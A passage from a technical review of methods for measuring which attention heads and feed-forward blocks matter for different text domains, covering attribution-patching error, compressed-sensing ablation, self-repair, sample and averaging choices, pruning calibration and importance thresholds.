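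The components with the largest effects tend to have larger errors than the median component. For the top five in Llama 3.1 8B, the correction reduced the average error on the name task from 19.8% to 8.4%. The error fell to 3.5% when Zhang and Wang split the replacement into five smaller steps and corrected each. On prompts that test factual knowledge, five steps reduced the error only from 53.2% to 48.7%. In Pythia-410M, a small research model, a single correction on the name task overshot and raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps reduced it to 18.0%.

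The corrections barely change the overall order of the heads. Kendall's $\tau$, which compares how two rankings order each pair of items, was between 0.35 and 0.72 for attribution patching against the true effects, depending on the model and task. Leaving ties aside, the two rankings agreed on the order of between 67% and 86% of pairs. The corrections raised $\tau$ by at most 0.015. They help most with deciding whether a particular head belongs near the top, and do little to make the scores reliable for every component.

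### Removing many heads at once

Gradient methods also need a score that changes smoothly, which benchmark accuracy does not. Bair and colleagues therefore still ablated heads but ran fewer ablations. The obvious approach, which they call greedy search, removes each head in turn, leaves out the one whose removal lowers accuracy the most, and repeats. Finding five heads among the 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B this way takes $5 \times 1{,}024 = 5{,}120$ evaluations of the model. A one-shot version removes each head once and selects the five that cause the largest drops, which takes 1,024 evaluations.

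Their alternative borrows from compressed sensing, a technique for reconstructing a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are close to zero. It works as follows:

1. Choose about 100 questions from the benchmark.
2. Draw up a table $\Phi$ with one row per evaluation and one column per head, and put a 1 wherever that evaluation will remove that head. The preferred version removes every head about equally often.
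3. For each row, zero the marked heads together and record the accuracy. The results form a list $y$.
4. Fit a Lasso regression, which explains the accuracies with as few heads as possible.
5. Take the five heads with the most negative coefficients.

The regression finds the list of head effects $x$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2m}\,\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

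Here $m$ is the number of evaluations, $\beta_0$ is the baseline accuracy, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty that pushes most entries of $x$ to zero. Bair and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 because higher values could reduce every coefficient to zero.

The mathematics experiment on Llama 3.1 8B used 100 evaluations, each with 2% of the heads (about 20) removed, so each head was missing from only about two evaluations. If accuracy drops sharply in both, and removing the other heads does no harm in other evaluations, the regression attributes the drop to that head.

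The method assumes sparsity and additivity. Sparsity means that only a few heads, $k$ out of $N$, matter much for the task. In theory, the number of evaluations needed is then proportional to $k \log(N/k)$, which is about 27 for five heads out of 1,024, before multiplying by an unknown constant. Additivity means that the damage from removing several heads together is about the sum of their separate effects. The regression treats any interaction between heads as noise.

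The table below shows how much the score on each task fell when Bair and colleagues removed the five heads that each search found in Llama 3.1 8B. MBPP is a set of short Python problems, and the last two tasks use the researchers' own prompts.

| Task | Greedy, 5,120 evaluations | One-shot, 1,024 | Compressed sensing | Evaluations | Compressed sensing, mean of three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
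| GSM8K | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 100 | 40.6 |
| MBPP | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 | 200 | 11.7 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 | 200 | 80.0 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 | 100 | 18.3 |

A simpler variant with purely random removals needed up to 400 evaluations. Removing five heads at random lowered scores by only 6.0 points on GSM8K and 1.2 on MBPP, so the search clearly finds heads that matter. But the comparison with the other searches overstates its advantage, because on every task the compressed sensing result that Bair and colleagues compared with greedy search was better than the method's average over three random seeds. By that average, compressed sensing beats one-shot search only on swearing.

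The evaluation counts also leave out tuning. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 evaluations with three different shares of heads removed, then keeping the setting whose top five heads do the most damage when removed. Running all nine combinations from scratch takes 1,800 evaluations, more than one-shot search, so the method saves evaluations only for someone who already knows which settings work.

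The methods agree poorly on individual heads. Measured against the one-shot results on GSM8K, compressed sensing recovered 0.33 of the top five heads with 100 evaluations, 0.40 with 200 and 0.53 with 300. Bair and colleagues attribute this to two heads accounting for most of the loss, while the rest matter too little for different methods to agree on them. This is plausible, but with 100 evaluations compressed sensing found only half of the top two on average. One-shot search is also an imperfect standard, since its top five shared three heads with greedy search on GSM8K and only one on MBPP. Accuracy on a sample of 100 questions moves in steps of one percentage point, so many heads with small effects will tie or change places by chance.

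Compressed sensing is better suited to finding one or two crucial heads than to profiling the importance of all heads. It uses Lasso, which sets most coefficients to zero by design, so it cannot compare the hundreds of heads with modest effects.

The additivity assumption can fail in either direction. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) divided large groups of heads into two parts, one of which was five induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. In four models, the damage from removing each part separately added up to well over the damage from removing the whole group. When heads compensate for each other's removal, the opposite happens, and removing them together does more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Bair and colleagues compared compressed sensing with ProxySPEX, a rival method that estimates interactions between heads, and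 the two did about equally well on GSM8K. However, they gave ProxySPEX a tenth of its usual budget and only three layers to search, so the result is weak evidence about whether interactions matter.

### Self-repair

Self-repair can involve whole layers. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing one attention layer could cause another to compensate. They were surprised to see this in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might be expected to encourage backups.

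*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John sentences. In the intact model, the right name's raw score is 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. Removing the three main heads that copy the right name, known as name movers, lowers this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Single removals therefore understate the importance of both groups, because the backups take over when the name movers are removed and contribute little while the name movers are present.

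To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head twice. If $S$ is the set of heads already removed and $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output, the score for head $u$ is

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\text{removing } u \text{ after } S) - \mathcal{E}(\text{removing } u \text{ alone})$$

A backup head scores high because its effect grows once the main heads are removed. Gong and colleagues judged the rankings by the chance that a known backup ranks above another head, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Single ablation scored 0.603 and their method scored 0.941. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the method's rankings depend on which heads are removed, not only on how much damage the removal does. The method requires choosing the set $S$ beforehand, which means already knowing the main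 heads.

Greedy search makes a similar conditional measurement, since it tests every remaining head again after each removal. This may be one reason it found sets of heads whose removal did more damage than those found by one-shot search on all four tasks. Compressed sensing rarely removes a head together with its backup. With 100 evaluations that each remove 2% of the heads, the expected number that remove both is $100 \times 0.02 \times 0.02 = 0.04$. Its coefficients therefore understate the importance of heads that have backups, as single removals do.

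Self-repair also occurs on ordinary text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for individual heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the model's training data, replacing each head's output with its output on other text. For each head, it used the 2% of tokens where the head's direct contribution to the prediction was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete.

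Researchers disagree about whether anything really takes over. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of the self-repair in the name task to two heads that normally push down the name the model is about to predict. With the name movers gone there is less to push down, so these heads do less harm. Ahmad and colleagues generalise this explanation. They model the contribution of a later unit $r$ as a straight line in the dose applied to an earlier one:

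$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

When $\gamma_r$ is negative, the unit acts as a counterweight, and its contribution rises as the earlier signal weakens. On this account, the unit already opposes the earlier signal in the intact model, and ablation only exposes that opposition. Of the 81 units they tested on true and false statements, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the responses at doses in between. However, they had selected units whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights is weak evidence about components in general.

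A counterweight leaves traces in the intact model, but Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a head that does nothing until another head is removed. Each explanation could be true of some heads, and in either case removing a single head gives it too low a score.

Self-repair would be a greater problem for comparisons between domains if it were stronger in some domains than in others. Suppose one head contributes as much to code as another does to prose, but only the prose head has a backup. Removing each head on its own would then make the code head look more important. The measurements so far come from name completion, factual statements and mixed text, and they do not establish whether backups are more common for some domains than for others.

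## Choosing the texts and averaging the scores

Changing the texts or how scores are averaged over them can change which components look important, even with the same scoring method.

### The texts that stand for a domain

Ferrando and Voita took 1,000 sentences for each domain from public datasets:

| Domain | Source | Largely missing |
|---|---|---|
| General text | C4 | Code, lists, headings |
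| Four languages | FLORES-200, in English, Russian, Italian and Spanish | Text originally written in the other three languages, and any language from outside Europe |
| Code | A CodeParrot collection of source files | Requests to write a program |
| Arithmetic | Addition and subtraction prompts by Stolfo and colleagues | Other operations, problems with several steps |

C4 is narrower than the label "general text" suggests. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), its makers dropped lines that did not end in a punctuation mark, pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with any word on a blocklist, and pages that a classifier rated less than 99% likely to be English. They also excluded text containing a curly bracket because, as *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) explains, curly brackets appear in many programming languages and the makers wanted only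 natural language. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that the punctuation rule alone removes around 30% of the tokens from a 2019 web crawl. Comparing C4 with code therefore means comparing complete English sentences with source files, and the contrast is probably sharper than it would be with unfiltered web pages.

The FLORES sentences are translations of the same English originals, so a difference between the English and Russian profiles cannot come from the subject matter. However, in *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), annotators in four languages reviewed FLORES+, the updated version of the dataset, and found many of the English sentences highly specialised or culturally loaded. The paper also recommends reducing the influence of names, which a translation can often carry over with little change.

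Source files have no sentences, so the code sample must consist of some other kind of excerpt. Ferrando and Voita do not report how long the excerpts are or which programming languages they are in.

The arithmetic prompts are the narrowest sample, but even addition may be too broad for a single average. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided two-number additions into 64 groups by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. For each group he scored the connections between components in Gemma 2 2B, then compared the groups' rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. When he linked groups with a correlation of at least 0.6, they formed about five families. One contained problems with numbers of equal length, and another contained problems whose first number was longer. At 0.4 all the groups merged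 into one family, so the model does handle them partly in the same way. Reversing the order of the two lengths sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 points. An "addition" profile therefore combines different patterns of scores, in proportions that depend on the lengths of the numbers in the sample.

### From one token to a whole domain

Getting from Ferrando and Voita's scores for single pieces, written $e^{h}_{i,j}$ for what head $h$ copies from token $j$ to token $i$, to a domain can take up to four steps:

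1. Add up the scores over source tokens, which gives one score per position: $s(h,i) = \sum_{j \le i} e^{h}_{i,j}$.
2. Average over the positions in a text.
3. Average over the texts in a dataset.
4. Average over datasets, if the domain is a group such as "non-English".

The profile formula given earlier merges the second and third steps, so every token counts equally and long texts count for more. Suppose a head's score averages 0.01 on a text of 90 tokens and 0.05 on a text of 10. Its average over all 100 tokens is 0.014, but the average of the two text scores is 0.03. The choice between these averages matters most for datasets whose texts vary a lot in length.

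The fourth step can hide a head that is important for only one language. A head that scores 0.03 on Russian and 0 on Italian and Spanish has a non-English average of 0.01, the same as a head that scores 0.01 on all three.

Averages over tokens hide differences in the same way. Suppose head A scores 0.2 on 10% of tokens and 0 on the rest, while head B scores 0.02 on every token. Different summaries of the same scores give different answers about which head matters more:

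| Summary | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Share of tokens above 0.01 | 10% | 100% |
| Share of tokens above 0.03 | 10% | 0% |
| Median score | 0 | 0.02 |
| Average rank (1 is the higher scorer) | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The mean reflects a head's total contribution. Activation frequency, the share of tokens on which a head's score is above a cutoff, reflects how often the head contributes, but raising the cutoff from 0.01 to 0.03 reverses the order of heads A and B. B has the better average rank because it ranks above A on 90% of tokens, and the size of A's lead on the other 10% doesn't affect the ranks. Ranks are useful for combining datasets whose scores have different scales, but they treat small and large gaps between neighbouring heads the same.

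A fourth option is to count the texts in which a component passes the cutoff. Suppose every text has 20 tokens and a head counts as selected when its average on that text is above 0.01. Head B is selected in every text. Head A is too if its active tokens are spread evenly, two per text, but it is selected in only 10% of texts if they all fall in one text out of ten. Unlike the mean or the token frequency, this count separates a head that responds to something common, such as a comma, from one that responds to a topic.

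Ferrando and Voita also plot activation frequencies for heads on C4. They count a head as active at a position if at least one of its pieces scores above 0.01. The cutoff applies before the pieces are added up, so a head that copies from ten tokens with a score of 0.005 each is never counted as active, although its total is 0.05. The frequencies are therefore biased towards heads that concentrate on one or two tokens. The same plot shows average scores for the feed-forward blocks, so the values for heads and blocks are different kinds of summary.

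In some cases, how the scores are summarized determines almost the whole result. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) extracted circuits from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for the task of completing a year with a later one. They compared circuits by Jaccard overlap, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either. With one attribution method and one type of replacement, the overlap with a common reference circuit was 0.571 for the circuit based on summed scores and 0.086 for the one based on median scores. Both circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of examples, so their performance gave no reason to prefer either. They had only 16 and 10 connections, so a few changes could shift the overlap considerably. Switching to the median made much less difference on subject–verb agreement,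 where the circuits were somewhat larger.

### Domains have different tokens

A component can have different average scores on code and web text even if it treats each token the same way in both, because the two domains contain different tokens. Ferrando and Voita's results on C4 suggest that this could well happen. They plotted the list of component scores at each position using t-SNE, which places similar lists close together on a two-dimensional map. Function words, such as prepositions and pronouns, formed clusters by part of speech, while nouns, verbs and other content words mostly shared one large cluster.

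The map also separated the first piece of a word from later pieces. Numbers formed two clusters for the same reason, one for first digits and one for later digits. This is partly because a group of heads in the lower layers merge the pieces of a split word and do almost nothing on the first piece. A text with many split words will raise these heads' averages whatever its subject. Long variable names in code could do this, and so could Russian words if the tokenizer splits them more often than English ones.

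The evidence for clustering is visual and comes from t-SNE, which can exaggerate the gaps between groups. Still, the scores followed the current token more closely than the next one, so the type of token being read strongly influences them.

The effect on a profile is easy to write down. Let $\pi_D(t)$ be the share of tokens in domain $D$ that are of type $t$, and let $\mu_D(c,t)$ be the average score of component $c$ on those tokens. The difference between two profiles is then

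$$I_{\text{code}}(c) - I_{\text{web}}(c) = \sum_t \big(\pi_{\text{code}}(t) - \pi_{\text{web}}(t)\big)\,\mu_{\text{web}}(c,t) \;+\; \sum_t \pi_{\text{code}}(t)\,\big(\mu_{\text{code}}(c,t) - \mu_{\text{web}}(c,t)\big)$$

The first sum comes from the token mix, and the second from the component scoring differently on the same type of token in code. Suppose a head scores 0.05 on punctuation and 0 on everything else, in both domains. If punctuation makes up 10% of web tokens and 40% of code tokens, the head averages 0.005 on web text and 0.02 on code. It looks four times as important for code, but the second sum is zero.

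A token's position matters as well as its type. In one cluster on the C4 map, 823 of the 826 points were the first full stop in a text. This is the token mentioned earlier that passes through Llama 2-7B almost unchanged. Until the last three layers, it plays the same role for later tokens as the beginning-of-text token, a marker that software can place before a text. This happens even when the full stop doesn't end a sentence, as in "St. Thomas".

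Other work has found massive activations at this token, meaning that a few entries in its vector are far larger than the rest. Because the vector is so large, each update is a tiny share of the sum, which probably explains the low scores. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that the first full stop keeps its massive activations in Llama 2-7B even when the text begins with the special marker, but that Llama 2-13B has them only at the starting token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) also reports that adding the marker does not change their positions in Llama 2-7B. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that in three Gemma models they appear only when the marker is present. The effect of the full stop in Llama 2-7B may therefore be absent in other models.

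In a sentence of 25 tokens, one token with a score near zero lowers a typical component's average by about 4%. This effect is small, but it applies to most components and may differ between domains. A short arithmetic prompt may have no full stop, and the first full stop in a source file may be the dot in a module name. Leaving the opening token and the first full stop out of the average would remove the problem.

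### A matched comparison

Ferrando and Voita did not separate the token mix from the domain. A comparison that did so could work as follows:

1. Label every token in both samples with its identity, its position in the text, and whether it begins or continues a word.
2. Keep only the tokens that occur in both domains, such as "for", "return", "if" and an opening parenthesis.
3. Sample them so that each combination of labels is equally common in both domains, then compute the two profiles again.
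4. Repeat this with several independent samples from each domain, and check whether profiles from different domains differ more than profiles from the same domain.

If a head's preference for code disappears after matching, the token mix explains it, but if the preference remains, the head responds differently to the same token when it appears in a program. Shuffling the code's tokens is a useful extra control because it keeps the mix but destroys the program's structure. C4 is a poor source of general text for this comparison because it has no curly brackets to match.

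Matching also has a drawback. Brackets and indentation are part of what makes a text code, so a head that responds to them may be useful for code even if it would respond the same way elsewhere. The matched profile measures only the effect of context, using the minority of tokens that the two domains share.

A study of word frequency shows why the repeated samples in step 4 matter. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models random lists of words and had them copy a word from earlier in the list. The task stayed the same, but the words came from four bands of frequency in the training data. To control for other properties, the researchers used only lowercase words and matched their lengths, which left 703 words per band. They drew three samples for each band and for a mixed control, and extracted 75 circuits in all.

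In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.366, while circuits from separate samples of the same band overlapped by only 0.385. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words with different components. Across the five models, the gap between the two figures was 0.013 to 0.032, which was statistically reliable but about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

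Bayat Makou and colleagues also counted how many of the five conditions selected each connection. In the largest model, only 15.4% of connections appeared in all five. Of the connections found in just one condition, which looked specialised, only 1–2% recurred across all three samples. Adding them to the shared connections improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own. They were therefore mostly general-purpose connections that happened to be selected once. Comparing a single code sample with a single web sample could also make general-purpose connections look specialised.

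### One ranking from fourteen datasets

The opposite approach is to average scores across many datasets to find components that matter everywhere. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues did this for OPT-66B, a Meta model with 66 billion parameters, in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2023). They scored the model's 4,608 attention heads with the gradient method of Michel and colleagues on 14 datasets, mostly question answering and common-sense reasoning, and ranked the heads by their average scores. They scored the 64 feed-forward blocks by removing each in turn.

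Pruning heads in the order found for each task left average accuracy almost unchanged until about 70% of them were gone. For feed-forward blocks, the limit was only about 20% when the prompts contained no solved examples, and about 10% when they did.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether the averaged order generalised by using it to prune heads for two datasets that had not contributed to it, and comparing the results with pruning by each dataset's own order. On MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, the two orders gave accuracies within one or two points of each other. However, accuracy stayed between about 20% and 26%, and guessing among the five options gives 20%, so there was little performance to lose. The averaged order worked less well on LAMBADA, the test closest to ordinary text prediction, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

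The agreement between individual tasks depends on how it is measured. Without solved examples in the prompt, the reading-comprehension task ReCoRD had a rank correlation of 0.13 with each of two reasoning tasks, COPA and Winogrande. Yet the top 30% of heads for ReCoRD included 71% of COPA's top heads and 76% of Winogrande's, where chance would give 30%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because an overlap that large should produce a rank correlation of nearly 0.4 even if the order within the top and bottom groups were random.

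The averaged ranking also correlates surprisingly weakly with the task rankings it was built from. With five solved examples in the prompt, its correlations with the 14 task rankings ranged from 0.26 to 0.43, hardly higher than the tasks' correlations with each other. If 14 rankings with those correlations to each other were averaged with equal weight, the result should correlate at around 0.6 with each of them, so the published correlations may understate how much the tasks agree. Either way, the study included only English text and no code, so its results support a shared set of heads for similar English tasks but not across the domains that Ferrando and Voita compared.

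### How much depends on the sample

For a domain average, 1,000 texts are often enough to make random error small. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 Small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With 1,000 independent prompts, the uncertainty in the mean would be $0.5/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 1.6% of its value. Gradient estimates varied more, often with a standard deviation larger than the mean. A standard deviation equal to the mean would give an uncertainty of about 3.2%.

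Rarely active components are harder to measure. Head A in the example above has a standard deviation three times its mean, so averaging over 1,000 independent tokens would leave a standard error of about 9.5% of the mean. A real sample has many more tokens, but they are not independent. If A responds only to database queries and only a few files contain any, its average depends on whether the sample includes those files.

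Lists of selected components are less stable than averages, because a small change in a score can move a component across the reporting cutoff. Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times, drawing examples at random with repeats allowed. Across three models and three tasks, the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.561. The average was 0.790 with newly generated datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. Overlap is probably lower under resampling because each resampled dataset leaves out about a third of the original examples. Circuits in the two Llama models were less stable than those in GPT-2 Small. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is at least 0.8.

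A larger sample cannot correct for texts that leave out part of what the model does. The clearest evidence comes from pruning, where researchers use a small set of calibration texts to decide which weights to delete. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) removed 60% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with two methods, always calibrating on 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The table shows the share of the original model's performance that remained.

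| Pruning method | Calibration texts | General | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT | C4 | 60.7% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| SparseGPT | MetaMath (mathematics) | 46.2% | 19.9% | 52.2% |
| SparseGPT | Equal mixture of four domains | 59.7% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| Wanda | C4 | 41.7% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| Wanda | Equal mixture of four domains | 40.9% | 14.7% | 15.8% |

When both methods used C4 to choose what to remove, they deleted almost everything the model needed to write code. Replacing three quarters of the general text with text from other domains lowered general performance by about one point under either method. Under SparseGPT, this mixture's advantage over C4 in overall performance grew from 4.6 points with 30% of weights removed to 18.8 points with 60% removed.

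These results concern individual weights, so they are only indirect evidence about heads and feed-forward blocks. SparseGPT also adjusts the weights it keeps to fit the calibration texts, so its figures reflect more than a ranking of importance. Wanda only ranks and deletes weights, and its smaller differences therefore better indicate how much the texts change the ranking.

Other pruning studies found that the effect of the calibration texts depends on what the researchers test. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025), calibrating on code instead of C4 raised the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by 60%, but barely changed how the pruning methods compared with each other. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) reports that mathematical calibration texts improved accuracy on hard mathematics by 7.1–8.4% over general text, but the benefit did not extend to other kinds of reasoning.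 In *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025), the choice of texts mattered a lot for judging the sentiment of reviews and much less for some other tasks.

Averaging over domains can hide these effects. When Xu and colleagues pruned with Wanda, calibrating on C4, Wikipedia or either of two mathematics datasets, the overall scores differed by less than one point. But retention of general ability and retention of coding ability each varied by about seven points across the four datasets.

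## Setting the threshold for what counts as important

Researchers have to choose a threshold above which a component counts as important, because the scores in a profile don't determine one. They also use thresholds to prune edges when extracting a subgraph and to choose which components to show in a figure. One paper may do all three, and a cutoff chosen to keep a plot readable can determine which heads readers think of as code heads.

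Ferrando and Voita use at least five cutoffs:

| Cutoff | Where they apply it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau = 0.04$ | Edges in GPT-2 Small and OPT-125m | Extracting the routes behind single predictions |
| $\tau = 0.03$ | Edges in GPT-2 Small, over many prompts | Extracting routes, then counting how often each head appears on them |
| $\tau = 0.01$ | What the heads of Llama 2-7B copy from each token | Deciding whether a head is active at a position |
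| Top 50% of heads | Llama 2-7B on C4 | Choosing which heads to plot |
| Average above 0.015 | Llama 2-7B on every domain except general text | Choosing which heads to plot |

The importances at each addition sum to one, so at most 24 edges into a node can exceed 0.04, at most 33 can exceed 0.03, and at most 99 can exceed 0.01. Later positions in the text have more candidate edges, which makes the threshold $\tau$ harder to pass there. Ferrando and Voita mention that feed-forward blocks and heads could have separate thresholds, because feed-forward blocks generally score higher, but they did not try this.

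None of the values of $\tau$ affects the domain profiles, but the comparison between domains depends on the 0.015 cutoff because readers see only the heads that pass it.

### What the 0.015 cutoff hides

If the 32 heads in a layer shared the whole attention update equally, each would score $1/32 \approx 0.031$. The residual takes a part of the total as well. If its share is $r$, an equal share for each head is

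$$\frac{1-r}{32}$$

which comes to 0.015 when the residual takes 52%. When the residual takes 80%, an equal share is only 0.006, and a head needs 2.4 times that to appear in the figure. The cutoff is therefore stricter in layers where the heads write less. If the heads in a layer have a combined score of 0.2, at most 13 of them can pass. Ferrando and Voita found that heads are more active in the lower layers of Llama 2-7B, so a single cutoff favours those layers. They do not explain why they chose 0.015.

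The cutoff is also one-sided. The figure leaves out low-scoring heads on code, arithmetic and other languages, but applies no such cutoff to general text. Four invented heads illustrate the effect:

| Head | Score on C4 | Score on code | Shown for code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.030 | 0.001 | No |
| Q | 0.030 | 0.014 | No |
| R | 0.014 | 0.016 | Yes |
| S | 0.002 | 0.040 | Yes |

Head P almost stops contributing on code and head Q keeps nearly half its score, but a reader could not tell them apart. Head R barely changes, yet it still appears as a head that matters for code. Only head S fits Ferrando and Voita's description of a specialised head.

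The cutoff may have shaped the reported findings. Those about heads concern gains in importance, such as heads that matter little on C4 but a great deal for addition. The reported declines are all in feed-forward blocks, to which the cutoff does not apply. Some heads probably do lose importance on code, since a head that merges the pieces of English words is less useful there, but the figure cannot show how many or by how much.

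The cutoff also affects comparisons between two specialised domains. Ferrando and Voita describe several heads as active for addition but not subtraction, or the reverse. If a head scores 0.05 on addition and falls below the 0.015 cutoff on subtraction, the two scores differ by at least 0.035. If it scores 0.016 on addition, the two scores may be almost equal. Ferrando and Voita also found heads for non-English text but none for a single language, and suggest that the model saw too little text in each. A head that averaged 0.012 on Russian and zero on Italian and Spanish could be specific to Russian, but it would fall below the cutoff for all three languages.

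### Rules that fix the number of components

The simplest rule is to keep the same number of heads every time. Bair and colleagues keep five, after filtering out the universal heads. They justify this number by noting that the loss levelled off as they removed more of the top mathematics heads from Llama 3.1 8B. They also argue that a task usually depends on fewer than five heads, so five leaves room for errors in the search.

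A plateau may also occur because the search cannot find the next heads. With 100 evaluations, compressed sensing recovered on average only two of the ten heads that one-shot search ranked highest. Removing heads further down such a list might do little damage because the list is wrong. The loss on GSM8K from removing the top five heads also grew from 40.6 points when the search used 100 evaluations to 52.4 when it used 300. The plateau shows that removing more heads from that list does little further damage, but it is weaker evidence about how many heads the task needs. Bair and colleagues also use five heads for every task in all six models, which have between 512 and 1,920 heads, so five is 1% of the total in one model and 0.3% in another.

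A percentage threshold adjusts for model size. Bansal and colleagues compared the top 30% of heads for different tasks, and Li and Subramani compared circuits using the top 10% of components. This gives every domain a set of the same size, which makes overlaps easier to compare. But the rule selects that many components whether or not they matter. The top half of the heads in Llama 2-7B is 512 heads even at the first full stop of a text, where almost all heads score near zero in most layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 10% is 102 heads, although two heads account for most of the loss on GSM8K. If researchers rank heads and feed-forward blocks together, the top 3% of Llama 2-7B could consist entirely of its 32 feed-forward blocks.

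Li and Subramani add a consensus threshold, which requires a component to rank in the top percentage of components on a minimum share of the examples. This removes components that score high on only a few unusual texts but keeps those that score high on everything. They found that the circuits of different tasks still shared many components.

Researchers can use a task circuit found in an earlier study to decide how much of a model to keep. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) took circuits from path patching, which traces effects along specific connections, and looked for the smallest pruned model that performed as well. For a task about gendered pronouns in GPT-2 Small, a standard pruning method needed 87 heads, while a version that scored heads by how their activations differed between contrasting prompts needed 38.

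However, the reference circuit may not have the right size. On a task that completes the documentation of a Python function, the pruned model beat the reference circuit even though it lacked some of that circuit's heads. So a set of components can be adequate without matching the one that researchers found first. Domain profiles have no reference circuit, since nobody has established which components handle code in general.

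### Rules that fix the score

The alternative is to set a minimum score and accept however many components pass. *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) did this twice to look for heads that matter both for English and for tasks without any language. The study covered 192 heads from six middle layers of Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model.

For English, Bektursun used 95 sentences to measure how strongly each head attends to tokens that match the current word. The cutoff was 1.5 times the average score of the 192 heads, and 38 heads exceeded it. For the other tasks, Bektursun froze the six layers and trained a small interface around them to copy bit strings, recall associations, add binary numbers and continue a simple grid pattern. Bektursun then zeroed one head at a time and counted a head as critical if the error rate rose by more than 0.03. Four heads passed the English cutoff and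 were also among the two most critical heads for at least one task.

A threshold set at a multiple of the mean adjusts to the scale of the scores, but one extreme score can change which other heads pass. Suppose eight of ten heads score 1, another scores 4 and the last scores 8. The mean is 2, so a threshold of 1.5 times the mean is 3, and two heads pass. If the top score rises to 18, the threshold becomes 4.5 and the head that scores 4 no longer passes, although its score has not changed. Comparing domains with this threshold can therefore make a head seem less important on code only because another head scores higher there.

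A cutoff based on a fixed increase in error is easier to interpret because it refers to performance, but the number of heads that pass it can still differ widely between tasks. In an appendix, Bektursun raises the cutoff to 0.05 and counts one critical head for recalling associations, 28 for the grid pattern, 42 for copying and 70 for addition. The heads that pass can also change when the interface is retrained. Removing the one critical head for recall originally raised the error by 0.097. In a retrained version, removing it together with the other three named heads raised the error only from 0.05 to 0.07, which is less than the original cutoff of 0.03 for a single head.

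Andersen and colleagues use standard deviations. In their automatic version of path patching, a head with effect $x$ passes if

$$|x| - |\bar{X}| > K \cdot \text{SD}(X)$$

where $\bar{X}$ and $\text{SD}(X)$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the effects. They tried values of $K$ from 1 to 2.5 and made the rule stricter for early layers by adding $2/\sqrt{lH}$ to $K$, where $l$ is the layer and $H$ is the number of heads per layer. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 heads per layer, a $K$ of 2 becomes 2.58 in the first layer and 2.17 in the last.

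This rule picks out heads with unusual effects, which are not necessarily important. If the effects of 1,024 heads were normally distributed noise, about 47 would still lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. Andersen and colleagues guard against this by adding no heads at a step unless at least one effect exceeds a minimum, such as 0.01.

Large effects cause the opposite problem because they inflate the standard deviation. If one of 100 heads has an effect of 10, another has an effect of 2 and the rest have none, the cutoff with $K = 2.5$ is 2.65, so the head with an effect of 2 fails. Without the head at 10, the cutoff would be 0.52 and the head with an effect of 2 would pass.

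Andersen and colleagues run the search with several values of $K$ and of the floor, then keep the smallest circuit that restores at least 75% of the model's original performance. The effective threshold is therefore the 75%, which is at least based on something the model does. Their pruning method uses a similar rule, removing heads and stopping just before performance drops sharply. This rule works for a task with right and wrong answers, and could work for loss on running text, but it gives no clear threshold if performance declines gradually.

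### What chance alone produces

Two sets of important heads will overlap somewhat even if they have nothing to do with each other. Suppose each set contains a random fraction $p$ of $N$ heads. The expected intersection is $p^2N$ and the union is about $2pN - p^2N$, so the Jaccard overlap is roughly

$$J \approx \frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

| Share of heads selected | Overlap expected by chance |
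|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.026 |
| 10% | 0.053 |
| 20% | 0.111 |
| 30% | 0.176 |
| 50% | 0.333 |

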